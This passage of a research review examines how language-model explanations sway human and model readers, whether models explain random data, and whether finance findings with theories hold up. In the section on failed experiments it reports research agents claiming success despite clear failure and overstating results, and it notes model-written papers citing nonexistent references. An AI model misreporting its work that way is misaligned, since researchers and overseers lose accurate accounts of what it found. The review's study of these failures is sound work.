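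About 70% of the answers were correct, but people with the explanation accepted 86.5%, compared with 71.5% for people with the PDF and 64.7% for people with the paragraphs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (81%, 86% and 83%, respectively), because someone who accepts nearly everything also accepts nearly all the correct answers. But these figures imply that people with the explanation caught only about 40% of the errors, compared with about 75% for the PDF and 80% for the paragraphs.

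The explanation group could not open the article, so comparing it with the PDF group does not isolate the effect of the explanations. But the paragraph group could not open the article either, and it still caught most of the errors. The instructions probably also played a part, because they told the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer, which makes it tempting to leave the checking to that AI. Irons and colleagues connect this with older research on automation, which found that tools that gather information usually help people, while tools that also recommend a decision make them less likely to notice errors.

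People who read the explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the PDF or the paragraphs, but they put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 in the PDF group). An explanation can thus raise a reader's confidence in what it explains even if the reader doesn't particularly trust the explanation. Trust in the AI was higher even though the researchers left in the explanations that contradicted a wrong answer.

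The differences were small for simple answers, such as a location, and large for answers that summarised a longer passage, such as a study's main finding. This fits the other experiments, in which rationales mattered for subjective criteria but not objective ones, and unsure students changed their minds most. Explanations appear to sway people most when checking is hard, as it is for the marker 7 team.

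Automation bias cannot be the only reason explanations sway people, because they also sway people who don't know who or what wrote them. In *Plausibility Machines* (2026), by Wessel, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 504 US adults rated the bias of a news article. Some then read an unlabelled explanation of the article's bias, written by either a language model or a human, and rated the article again. Only the model's explanations significantly increased how much bias people saw.

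For articles that really were biased, this brought readers closer to the judgement of experts. For articles with little or no bias, readers saw more bias than was there after reading the model's explanation and agreed less with the experts. Human explanations were more restrained and more accurate overall. The result for low-bias articles is descriptive, so it is weaker than the main finding. The researchers suggest it arises because a model prompted to identify bias will identify some, however little there is. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that an explanation can make people see a pattern that isn't there.

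### When explanations made little difference

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that persuasive explanations did not make people's decisions worse, contrary to their expectation. Their 320 online volunteers looked at a table of facts about a person and predicted whether that person would pass a course, or whether they earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw GPT-4o's explanation of it, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44).

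The explanations affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because they put people off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People could therefore defer more while their accuracy stayed the same, because gains on right predictions would roughly cancel losses on wrong ones, as partly happened with the medical students.

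The volunteers in this experiment also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could find out how far to trust the AI. Researchers rarely get such feedback, and it may take years to arrive. The rationale for marker 7 is written in a calm, textbook style, closer to the neutral explanations than the pushy ones, so being wary of exaggerated language would not protect the team from it.

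Explanations can improve judgement a little. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants could not solve the problems themselves. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the correct answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74% of the correct answers and 58% of the wrong ones. Those who saw the answer with the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, accepted 75% of the correct answers and 54% of the wrong ones.

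Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that such explanations increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Nearly all of the increase was for correct answers, and people given one-sided explanations judged 58% of answers correctly, compared with 54% for people given none and 50% expected from guessing. One possible reason is that a reader who knows some physics may spot a step that doesn't follow in a worked solution to a physics problem. An explanation of a chance result need not contain any mistake of that kind.

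A fifth group read arguments both for and against each answer. They accepted 68% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate for wrong answers in any group. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, people separated correct from wrong answers best when they saw no rationale at all, which makes showing both sides look less promising. But those volunteers could judge the answers by common sense, while people given the exam problems had little to go on except the arguments.

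### Language models as readers

Explanations can also sway language models, which matters if a research team asks a second model to check the first one's explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use were reliable. In one of five experiments, the researchers had altered some of the input data so that the resulting forecasts no longer reflected real consumption. The models flagged 30% of these corrupted forecasts as unreliable when they saw only the data and some statistics about the forecast, but 15% when they also saw a written explanation. Explanations also made the models slightly more likely to approve forecasts from sound data, raising the share they correctly called reliable from 95% to 98%.

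In another experiment, some judges got an explanation that belonged to a different week. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for the right explanation and 3.81 for none. Lukassen and colleagues infer that the presence of text raises confidence more than its content does. The differences are small, and the gap between the wrong explanation and none narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The halved detection rate on corrupted data is much stronger evidence, but it concerns two models and one kind of tampering, and it can't show how people would react.

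*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) compares how language models and human experts interpret medical abstracts, some of which contained *spin*, wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Spin shifted the models' assessments of the treatment more than the experts', although the models were good at detecting it. A model used to review the marker 7 paper could therefore be more influenced by spin than a human reviewer. The comparison is also unusual because it includes experts judging research findings. However, spin changes how authors describe a result and need not offer a mechanism for it.

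### Researchers and spurious findings

Before most of these experiments appeared, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI tools could lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do. They describe, for example, an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people mistake access to an explanation for their own understanding. They based their argument on earlier research into how people depend on other people's knowledge, and did not test it on scientists using AI.

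A direct test would have researchers judge real and spurious findings, some with model-written rationales and some without. No such trial appears to have been published, though one could exist in a specialist journal. Without one, any figure for how much a rationale sways researchers is a guess.

The effect on researchers may be smaller. They see the p-value and the sample size along with the explanation, they have more than a few minutes to decide, and their colleagues may object. In most of the experiments, the AI also stated a verdict. The reply about marker 7 is written as if the association were real but includes no separate verdict that it is, and the team uses the statistical test to decide. In the headline experiment, 70% of the shift came from the label. If that is any guide, only the smaller part of the effect would carry over to researchers.

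Expertise protects readers less dependably. The MIT Solve experts responded to rationales much as other screeners did, and people who thought they knew about a headline were no better protected than others. Neuroscientists did resist explanations padded with irrelevant neuroscience, but the marker 7 rationale has no irrelevant material for an immunologist to notice.

The models in these experiments, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are well behind today's best. Newer models make fewer mistakes in diagnosis or physics, so readers who defer to them on such questions will more often be right. Their explanations of chance results are not more reliable in the same way, and if these explanations are also better written, readers will see even less reason to doubt them.

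## Will a language model explain a result that is only noise?

A researcher who cannot think of any mechanism for a result has a reason to doubt it. Nobody believes that a Beatles song made students younger, even with p = 0.040, because a song cannot change a date of birth. An immunologist who knew of no way for marker 7 to affect the brain might have asked how many other markers the team had tested. A language model that suggested a mechanism for every result would remove this reason for doubt.

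How often language models decline to explain noise varies widely. When researchers asked five models to explain the pattern in random numbers, the models usually supplied an explanation. Most of them stopped doing so when the prompt allowed the answer "random". When a more recent model analysed scrambled data itself and had to say whether there was an effect, it mostly answered no.

### Random numbers and random genes

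In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models 100 series of five random whole numbers, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49. The first prompt asked the models to explain "the regularity" in each series, which implied there was one, much as the marker 7 team's question implied a link with delirium. A second prompt added that the model could call the series random if it found no significant regularity. The table shows how often each model called a series random.

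| Model | Asked to explain the regularity | Also allowed to answer "random" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 28% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking version) | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |

The extra sentence raised the average from 13% to 76%, though Gemini's share barely changed compared with the others. The models still explained almost all the series that did have a pattern, either a constant difference or a constant ratio.

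Some of the explanations under the first prompt were correct, because five random numbers can fit a rule by luck, but many were wrong. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave explanations based on atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes, even where these did not match the random numbers. The researchers also used o3 to judge all the answers, and it accepted only 52 of its own 100. So o3 could often detect that an explanation failed when asked to check it, even though it had given that explanation itself.

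Permission to decline helped less when a series looked almost regular. For arithmetic series with one number off by one, the share of acceptable answers rose from 42% to 54%, while for random series it rose from 27% to 78%. The smaller gain matters because spurious findings usually look like patterns too, which is why people ask for an explanation of them.

Experiments often produce a list of genes that are active together, and biologists then look for a function the genes share. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2025) describes an older test, run in 2023 and 2024, of whether models could do this. The team took 100 lists of genes with a known common function and made 100 matching lists of genes drawn at random. The models had to name the shared function, write an essay supporting the name and give a confidence score. If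 their confidence was zero, they were to answer "system of unrelated proteins".

GPT-4 declined to name 87% of the random lists, and gave 96% of the real ones medium or high confidence. In this task, a confident name from GPT-4 was a useful sign that the genes had something in common. The other four models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2) were falsely confident about random lists. GPT-3.5 named the real lists about as well as GPT-4, so a model can evidently be good at explaining real patterns and still fail to recognise when there isn't one.

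Hu and colleagues also ran the usual statistical method, which checks whether a list overlaps with known gene groups more than chance would predict. It found no significant function for 73% of the random lists, so GPT-4 was more cautious. But GPT-4 may also have missed real functions. On 300 gene lists from real experiments, it named a function for 135, while the statistical method found a significant function for 229, though many of those functions fitted only a few of the genes. Nobody knows how many of GPT-4's refusals were correct.

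Those models are several generations old, and no one appears to have published the same test with current ones. The closest newer evidence is *SciHorizon-Gene* (2026), a benchmark of gene knowledge, which found that models tend to hallucinate answers about poorly annotated genes. Those genes do have functions that the models don't know, so this is a different failure from naming a common function for a random gene list, which has none.

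### Scrambled datasets

In both of these tests, the models answered from the prompt and their training. An *agent*, a language model that can also open files and run programs, can analyse the data before it answers. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex as an agent on eleven datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent chose and ran its own analysis, then gave both an explanation and a score from 0 (a strong "No") to 100 (a strong "Yes").

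For each dataset, the researchers ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on a copy in which they had shuffled every column separately. A column of ages, for example, still contained the same ages, but they no longer belonged to the same people, so any relationship between age and the outcome was gone. The runs on the shuffled copy are a *negative control*, which applies the same procedure to material where the effect is known to be absent.

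The researchers also varied details that should not affect a competent analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic labels, swapped the names, or opened the question by stating a strong belief that the answer was "Yes" or "No". Counting the "Yes" and "No" openings separately, each of these five variations accounted for 20 of the 100 runs.

They then applied two checks. The "Yes" check tests whether the agent's average score on the real data is significantly above 50. The overlap check compares the spread of scores on real and scrambled data. An overlap of 0 means the two are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2, a threshold the researchers chose.

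| Question | Average score, real data | Average score, scrambled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a teacher's beauty affect student ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 94 | 27 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64 | 23 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70 | 30 | 0.07 | Both |
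| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | "Yes" only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 30 | 25 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 21 | 25 | 0.68 | Neither |
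| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 21 | 30 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's tendency to follow the majority vary with culture and age? | 34 | 32 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. For those that failed, the agent leaned towards "No" on both the real and the scrambled data. The school question was the only one where it leaned towards "Yes" without clearly separating real data from noise.

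Rewolinski and colleagues summarise this by saying that an affirmative conclusion is not well supported in six of the datasets. That is accurate, but it could suggest that the agent wrongly affirmed six effects, when on average it affirmed only one of the six. They warn against relying on a single run, because each of the eleven datasets produced a "Yes" at least once. A researcher who ran the agent once could get an unlucky answer, and one who kept running it until it answered "Yes" would be selecting the result.

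The agent's average score on the scrambled school data was 17, the second lowest of all, so it was not finding an effect in noise. The scores overlapped because those on the real school data varied widely, and many were as low as the scores for noise. Five to ten runs were enough to determine whether most datasets passed, but the school and mortgage questions, with averages close to 50, needed 50 or more runs.

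On average, the agent did not explain noise as if it were a finding. Its scores for scrambled data ranged from 7 to 32, all on the "No" side. In a further test on artificial data, its scores generally moved in the right direction as the researchers added a real effect. The opening statements of belief had little influence, since the choice among the five versions accounted for less than 6% of the variation in scores on any dataset.

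The prompt probably helped, because it included instructions to consider statistical significance and to answer "No" where there was no evidence of a relationship. The datasets were also public, so the model's training data may have included some of the published answers. Passing both checks shows only that the agent gives a "Yes" consistently and that the answer depends on something in the data. That something could be a bias, so the "Yes" may still be wrong.

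### How scrambled data can still give a "Yes"

Some runs on scrambled data still ended in a confident "Yes". A few are expected by chance, but Rewolinski and colleagues read the agent's explanations and traced the vast majority of these answers to one or both of two mistakes.

One was misreading the p-value. In a scrambled copy of the data on affairs, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of those with children had had an affair. The p-value for the difference was 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for age, religion and other factors. Both values mean the data are entirely compatible with no effect. The agent reported them correctly, then wrote that the data "provide evidence" that parents have fewer affairs, and gave a score of 80.

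The other was trying several tests and relying on the most favourable. In a scrambled copy of the chimpanzee data, the agent found no significant effect of age (p = 0.31) or of help from another chimpanzee (p = 0.14), but it found a significant effect of sex (p = 0.012). It gave a score of 60 and called the answer "a weak yes". Three independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 14% of the time, and the agent had also tried other statistical models and found nothing. This is a smaller version of the marker 7 problem, in which the agent both selected the result and wrote the rationale.

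A reader of either explanation could catch the mistake because the agent also listed the unfavourable results. The marker 7 team's reply would be harder to fault because it contains no statistics.

Repeating such an analysis is a better check than asking a model how much to trust it. The researchers had a second agent read each analysis and estimate how many of 100 slightly different analyses would give a higher score. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the other runs' results (0.34 for real data and 0.18 for scrambled data, where there was nothing to find).

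Human analysts are inconsistent as well. The football dataset comes from a project in which 29 teams analysed the same data. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the teams' reports on the scale used for the agent, and 76% of the reports were scored "Yes", compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human conclusions were more evenly spread across the scale. No human teams analysed the scrambled data, so the experiment can't show whether people would have found fewer effects in noise than the agent did.

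### Explanations of untrained networks

Some researchers use language models to explain the inner workings of other language models. They break a network's internal activity into thousands of *features*, each active on certain pieces of text. A language model reads text that activates a feature and writes a short explanation of what the feature responds to. To score the explanation, a model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in other text. High scores seem to show that the method has found concepts the network learned.

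Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by applying the method to models that had learned nothing. They replaced the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with random values in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Explanations of the random models often scored about as well as explanations of the trained ones, particularly for the larger models.

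The explanations of a random network's features could still be accurate, because the network receives real text and treats the same word in much the same way each time. Many of the features responded to a single word or part of a word, which an explanation could correctly name. Heap and colleagues also fed a trained network random numbers in place of words, which removed this regularity. The scores fell to about chance, so the scoring method could recognise pure noise.

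The scores could not show whether an explanation described something the network had learned. Trained networks had more abstract features, especially in later layers, but the average scores did not reflect this. A biased result can mislead a research team in the same way. If the patients with high levels of marker 7 were older, a model could accurately describe how the marker differs between the two groups and still be wrong about why patients became delirious.

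### Hypotheses of no effect

For marker 7, the correct hypothesis is that the marker has nothing to do with delirium. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that models seldom suggest such hypotheses without being asked. They gave 26 models the research puzzle and background from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had them propose hypotheses, which 6,749 of the papers' authors then rated.

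Scientists propose null hypotheses infrequently, and every model in the study did so significantly less often, including two research agents that could search the web. This finding comes from a program that classified the hypotheses, not from the scientists' ratings. The study's summary makes the stronger claim that no model "spontaneously proposes null hypotheses".

Bao and colleagues think the training text is the cause, because scientists publish far more positive findings than null ones. They also examined 39 million papers and found that the share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling in medicine and social science, but rose after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Language models may have caused the rise, but the timing alone does not show this because other things also changed in those years.

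A model that rarely proposes a null hypothesis may still be able to accept one. GPT-5.2-Codex did so on most of the scrambled data, where the question made "No" an obvious option. The survey is a better guide to open questions, such as what might explain a puzzling result. The model is then likely to leave chance off its list of explanations.

### Failed experiments and over-interpreted results

When a model runs a whole research project, it also has to recognise when its own experiment has failed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper, mainly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Code. Three of the attempts failed. The agents often reported success despite clear signs of failure, and described modest results as the first of their kind. In one case, they went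 on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline system they were using for comparison performed 95% below its published level.

The agents misread results partly because they evaluated experiments using summaries that an agent had written during the work instead of the raw output, so an optimistic summary at one stage became the evidence for the next. Trehan and Chopra suspect that the optimism comes from training that rewards models for being agreeable, but they did not test this. With four projects and no systematic measurements, they can show that such misreadings happen but not how often. The one project that succeeded produced a paper reporting that a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards did not work well. So the agents could report a negative result when it was the paper's main finding, although people also edited that paper to tone down its claims.

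Kosmos is a research agent from Edison Scientific. Given a dataset and a goal, it spends up to 12 hours analysing data, reading papers and forming hypotheses, then writes reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The scientists could confirm 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted or combined results.

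These percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 interpretive statements, the true rate for that group could plausibly lie anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Still, the other studies also suggest that interpretation would be the weak point. Mitchener and colleagues, who include staff of the company, say this is probably because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

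In one of the researchers' own examples, Kosmos proposed a biological mechanism based on a weak result. It was studying a genetic variant linked to type 2 diabetes, and searched several databases for proteins that might regulate five genes near the variant. Of twelve candidate proteins, only ATF3 gave a significant result (p = 0.042), which was based on two of the five genes. Another database match for ATF3 was not significant (p = 0.31). Kosmos then described "a plausible protective pathway" in which the variant increases the binding of ATF3, changes how pancreatic cells respond to stress and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The researchers describe independent support for the involvement of two of the genes, but none of it concerns ATF3.

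In another run, on ageing in the mouse brain, Kosmos found that neurons in a vulnerable region made less of a certain protein with age. Its first hypothesis was that related proteins made up for the loss. But nine of them declined too, so it dropped that idea and proposed that the combined decline marks the neurons for removal by immune cells. Dropping a hypothesis that the data contradict is good practice, but Kosmos had a mechanism available whether the related proteins went up or down. The evidence for the decline itself is that the researchers found it again in an independent dataset.

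### Can a model explain anything?

Taken literally, the claim fits Llama 3.3, which never called a random series random until the prompt allowed it. It doesn't fit GPT-4 on random genes or GPT-5.2-Codex on scrambled data. Both usually declined, but their instructions also told them what to do if they found nothing. The same kind of instruction changed the behaviour of four of the five models in the number test, but worked much less well for Gemini and for nearly regular series. A researcher therefore can't assume that permission to decline is enough without testing the model on known noise.

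The marker 7 team's question had none of the features that helped. The team asked why the marker leads to delirium, not whether it does. They gave the model no data to analyse and did not mention the other nineteen tests, so it could not have worked out how likely a chance result was. Even if they had offered "this may be chance" as a possible answer, the model would have had only the p-value and general knowledge to judge by.

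General knowledge may not help a model much with this kind of result. A model can detect that genes drawn at random usually have nothing obvious in common, but each of the team's markers was on the list because someone thought it might be involved in delirium. Any marker that came out significant by chance would therefore already have had a plausible way to affect the brain. The spurious findings that researchers are most likely to bring to a model are about variables that experts picked for their plausibility, and none of these experiments tested whether models decline to explain such findings.

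## Have findings that came with a theory held up better?

In finance, having a theory made almost no difference to how well findings held up in later data. If a plausible mechanism were a sign of a real finding, those with a theory should have done better. Published predictors of share returns, most of which came with an explanation, lasted about as well as patterns that a computer found by searching through company accounts. Predictors explained by theories of risk did no better than the rest, and may have done worse.

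### What later returns can show

A *return predictor* is a fact about a company that tends to be followed by higher or lower returns on its shares. For example, companies whose assets have recently grown fast have tended to earn their shareholders less than other companies. To measure a predictor, researchers rank companies by it once a year, then calculate the return on a portfolio that buys the shares at one end of the ranking and sells short (bets against) those at the other. If this long-short return averages well above zero, the predictor would have helped an investor choose between shares.

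A published predictor is based on returns from a particular period, such as 1963 to 1990. Later returns are a fair test because nobody could have used them to choose the predictor. After the original period, a fluke should earn about nothing, while a real predictor should keep earning something, though possibly less than before.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, describe the fall with a simple model. In the original period, a predictor's average return is $\mu + \bar{\varepsilon}$, where $\mu$ is the true expected return and $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is luck. Later, its expected return is $\mu + \Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is any real change. The expected fall is therefore

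$$(\mu + \bar{\varepsilon}) - (\mu + \Delta\mu) = \bar{\varepsilon} - \Delta\mu$$

Researchers report the predictors that did well, so luck inflates the reported returns on average. But the true return can shrink too, because investors who read about a predictor buy the favoured shares and push up their prices. Publication would not stop Marker 7 from predicting delirium, so a fall in returns is weaker evidence of a fluke than a failed replication in medicine.

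### Published predictors and mined ones

The economist John Cochrane argues in a well-known textbook that the best hope of finding patterns that last is to understand the economic risks behind them. On this view, some shares earn more because they do badly in bad times, and investors want to be paid for bearing that risk. Chen and colleagues call the belief that theory protects against flukes the "Cochrane Conjecture" and, as far as they know, were the first to test it.

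They took 173 predictors from academic journals and compared them with the results of data mining, a search that deliberately used no theory. The search started with 242 items, nearly all from company accounts, such as total assets and inventories. A program divided these items by one another, or divided the change in one by the earlier value of another, which gave 29,315 ratios. For each published predictor, the researchers kept every ratio with a t-statistic above 2.0 (roughly p < 0.05) in the predictor's original sample period. That left about 6,000 ratios per predictor. They then scaled every long-short return to average 1% a month in the original period and looked at the returns afterwards.

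The published predictors went on to earn 52% of their original return on average, and the mined ratios 50%. If a predictor has earned 1% a month, learning that it came from a peer-reviewed paper rather than a blind search should raise the forecast of its future return by about 0.02 percentage points a month. The gap may be slightly larger in a revision from December 2025. *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, a blog post by the quantitative trader Varma, gives the revised figures as 56% for published predictors and 50–51% for mined ones, which are still too close to tell apart statistically.

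Neither group appears to be mostly noise. If no ratio predicted anything, about 5% of the 29,315 would have passed the t-statistic test by chance, but about 20% did. Mining data from 1963 to 1980 also turned up most of the themes that finance journals later covered, such as investment, share issuance and inventory growth, some of which weren't published until decades later. The strongest mined patterns from those years kept their full returns, on average, until 2004, then weakened.

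Chen and colleagues also mined the letters of companies' ticker symbols, the short codes that identify shares on an exchange, to see what happens when there is nothing to find. They formed 3,160 portfolios, such as one that buys companies whose ticker starts with A and bets against those starting with B. The portfolios that looked good in the original periods earned about zero afterwards, even though the ticker search was only about a tenth as large as the accounting search. How far a selected result can be trusted therefore depends heavily on how many real effects there were to find, as well as on the size of the search.

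### Theories of risk

Many of the 173 papers did not explain their predictor in the way Cochrane recommended. Chen and colleagues read them and sorted the predictors by the argument each paper made. About 20% rested on risk and 61% on mispricing, meaning investors had made a mistake. The remaining 20% or so had no settled explanation. One such paper, from 1981, showed that small companies earned more, though "it is not at all clear why".

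Returns from predictors based on mispricing should fade once investors learn of the mistake, while those that compensate for risk should last, because publication doesn't remove the risk. In the researchers' main regression, however, returns fell by 71% for the risk-based predictors and by 42% for the others. The difference of 29 percentage points has a standard error of 15, which puts it just short of significance at the usual 5% level. It shrinks to 23 points after adjusting for the general weakening of predictors since 2004. The data are therefore only weak evidence that having a risk theory made the decline worse. They leave little doubt that returns from the risk-based predictors fell (p < 0.001), which a correct and stable theory of risk would not predict.

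Mathematical rigour did not help either. Of 199 predictors in the wider collection, 25 had a formal model behind them, and six of those models were calibrated to match real data in detail. Predictors with more rigorous models had lower later returns. One of the six predicted high returns for companies that own a lot of real estate, on the grounds that they suffer more when productivity drops. Its model took sophisticated computation to solve and matched many features of the US economy. The predictor earned 0.01% a month from 2005, when the original data ended, to 2022. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that a detailed mechanism made a finding more likely to hold up.

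Chen and colleagues offer two interpretations. One is that a talented theorist can justify almost any pattern, so a model is little evidence that the pattern is real. The other is that peer reviewers reject some theories, but the ones they accept are based on risks that real investors don't worry about.

### Could the comparison be unfair to theory?

The mined ratios might have had stronger statistics, which would hide a benefit of theory. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only mined ratios whose t-statistic was within 10% of the published predictor's and whose average return was within 30%. The mined ratios again did about as well as the published predictors overall, and better than the risk-based ones. This matched comparison is the most relevant to the marker 7 team because it measures what an explanation adds when the statistics are similar.

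Publication may also have weakened the predictors that came with theories, because investors can read about them in a journal and trade on them. Most of the mined ratios had never been published, but many resemble published predictors, so trading could have weakened them too. When the researchers excluded ratios that resembled anything already published, the remaining ratios with stronger statistics did about as well as the published predictors, and those with weaker statistics generally did somewhat worse. Theorists may still have picked better predictors, which then weakened after publication. But it is hard to defend the risk theories this way, because a reward for taking risk should persist after investors learn about it.

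In the December 2025 version, the predictors that came without an explanation kept between 9 and 31 percentage points more of their original performance, depending on the measure. Varma takes this to mean that the less theory a finding has, the better it does. Chen and colleagues offer another explanation. Many of the unexplained predictors use past share returns, which the accounting search left out, and several predictors of that kind have done well. Journals might also demand stronger data from a paper that offers no theory. Either would make the unexplained predictors look good even if lacking an explanation were no advantage.

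A more serious limit is that nobody knows which theories came before the findings they explain. Some researchers may have derived a prediction and then looked at the data, while others may have found a pattern and then looked for a reason. If the second practice was common, many of the theory-backed findings that Chen and colleagues compared with mined ones were also mined, with an explanation added afterwards, so it is not surprising that the two groups held up about equally well. Their result applies to theory as finance researchers used it in papers published between 1973 and 2016, before language models could write such explanations.

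### Several theories for one result

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, show how easily a theory can now be added to a finding. They mined more than 30,000 possible return predictors from accounting data, kept the 95 that passed a demanding series of tests, and had language models write several complete papers about each, with a different theoretical justification every time. Their 2025 working paper, *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, describes the filtering in detail, though in that version 96 predictors remained.

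| Requirement | Signals left |
|---|---|
| None (all combinations) | 31,460 |
| No duplicates | 29,315 |
| Enough companies and at least 30 years of data, up to the end of 2023 | 17,074 |
| Significant when comparing the top and bottom tenths of companies | 7,102 |
| Also significant when comparing the top and bottom fifths | 1,249 |
| Also significant when large companies set the boundaries between groups | 808 |
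| Also significant when larger companies count for more | 640 |
| Also significant after adjusting for six known factors | 183 |
| Robust against closely related published predictors | 96 |

These signals are very different from marker 7. Chance alone would have made about 850 of the 17,074 signals significant in the first test, but more than 7,000 were. Some of the 96 survivors could still be due to chance, because all the tests used the same price history and there was little later data to check them against. But the exercise gives no reason to think most of them are spurious.

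The writing was almost entirely automatic. GPT-3.5 gave each signal a respectable name, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the text. Its instructions included devoting about 300 words of the introduction to economic mechanisms that would justify the signal's predictive power. The process produced three papers for each signal, 288 in all, with the hypotheses presented before the results, as is customary. Some of the supporting references did not exist. Novy-Marx and Velikov call this a way to "industrialize" HARKing.

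Three theories of one result can all be true, since a share can be both risky and mispriced. But they often imply different future returns, because a return should last if it rewards risk and fade if it comes from investors' mistakes. The model could write all three theories from the same statistics, so finding one convincing is no reason to choose it over the others.

Novy-Marx and Velikov had a language model write papers only about signals that passed their tests. They did not ask it to explain failed signals or portfolios built from ticker letters. Without such a negative control, we cannot tell whether theories for real signals would look any better than theories for noise. They also did not measure readers' beliefs. The exercise does show that full theoretical introductions have become easy to produce, even with models that are now well behind the best.

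They point out that researchers had an incentive to add a theory long before language models existed. Reviewers and editors in finance often insist that a paper about a new pattern include an "economic story", even when other researchers would be better placed to explain it. When a paper needs a theory to be published, the theory is weak evidence that the finding is real. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found so little difference.

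### Writing the mechanism before the test

A language model can also propose the theory first. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, an AI agent had to write down a formula, the direction in which the formula should predict returns, and an economic mechanism before each test. It could build formulas from 66 accounting variables and 24 operations, such as ratios, growth rates and moving averages. The agent worked on eight pairs of themes, such as profitability and investment, over seven rounds, and revised its ideas after seeing the results of each round.

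The agent proposed 280 signals, and 159 were statistically significant in the direction it had predicted. When the researchers tested the signals together in regressions, 38 still helped predict returns beyond what the others did. Only about six to nine passed the strictest checks, which corrected for the number of tests and compared each signal with 209 published predictors.

That is between 2% and 3% of the proposals. Novy-Marx and Velikov kept 0.6% of the signals they tested, but the difference doesn't establish that starting with a mechanism makes a signal more likely to hold up. The two studies used different tests, and the agent, unlike a blind search, learned from its failures. The share of its proposals that were significant rose from 44% in the first round to 78% by the sixth. Since every round used the same historical returns, a later mechanism was partly a response to the data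 it was supposed to predict. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore base their conclusions on the later checks, not the first screen.

In one case, the agent first proposed that companies earning more profit per dollar of research spending would have higher returns. The data pointed strongly the other way. The agent then decided that the amount a company spends on research mattered instead, rebuilt the signal around that idea and eventually got a strong result. It proposed this second mechanism only after seeing the data. A good researcher might have done the same, but readers of a paper that reported only the final version would not know that the first mechanism had failed. Liu and colleagues kept the full record of proposals, failures and revisions, so readers can see how the explanation changed.

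Even the first round's 44% could reflect recall as well as reasoning, because a language model's training data includes papers about which accounting ratios predicted returns in the same decades. Liu and colleagues report that the agent beat a program that searched for signals mechanically. But the program searched within one theme at a time while the agent combined two, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of having a mechanism.

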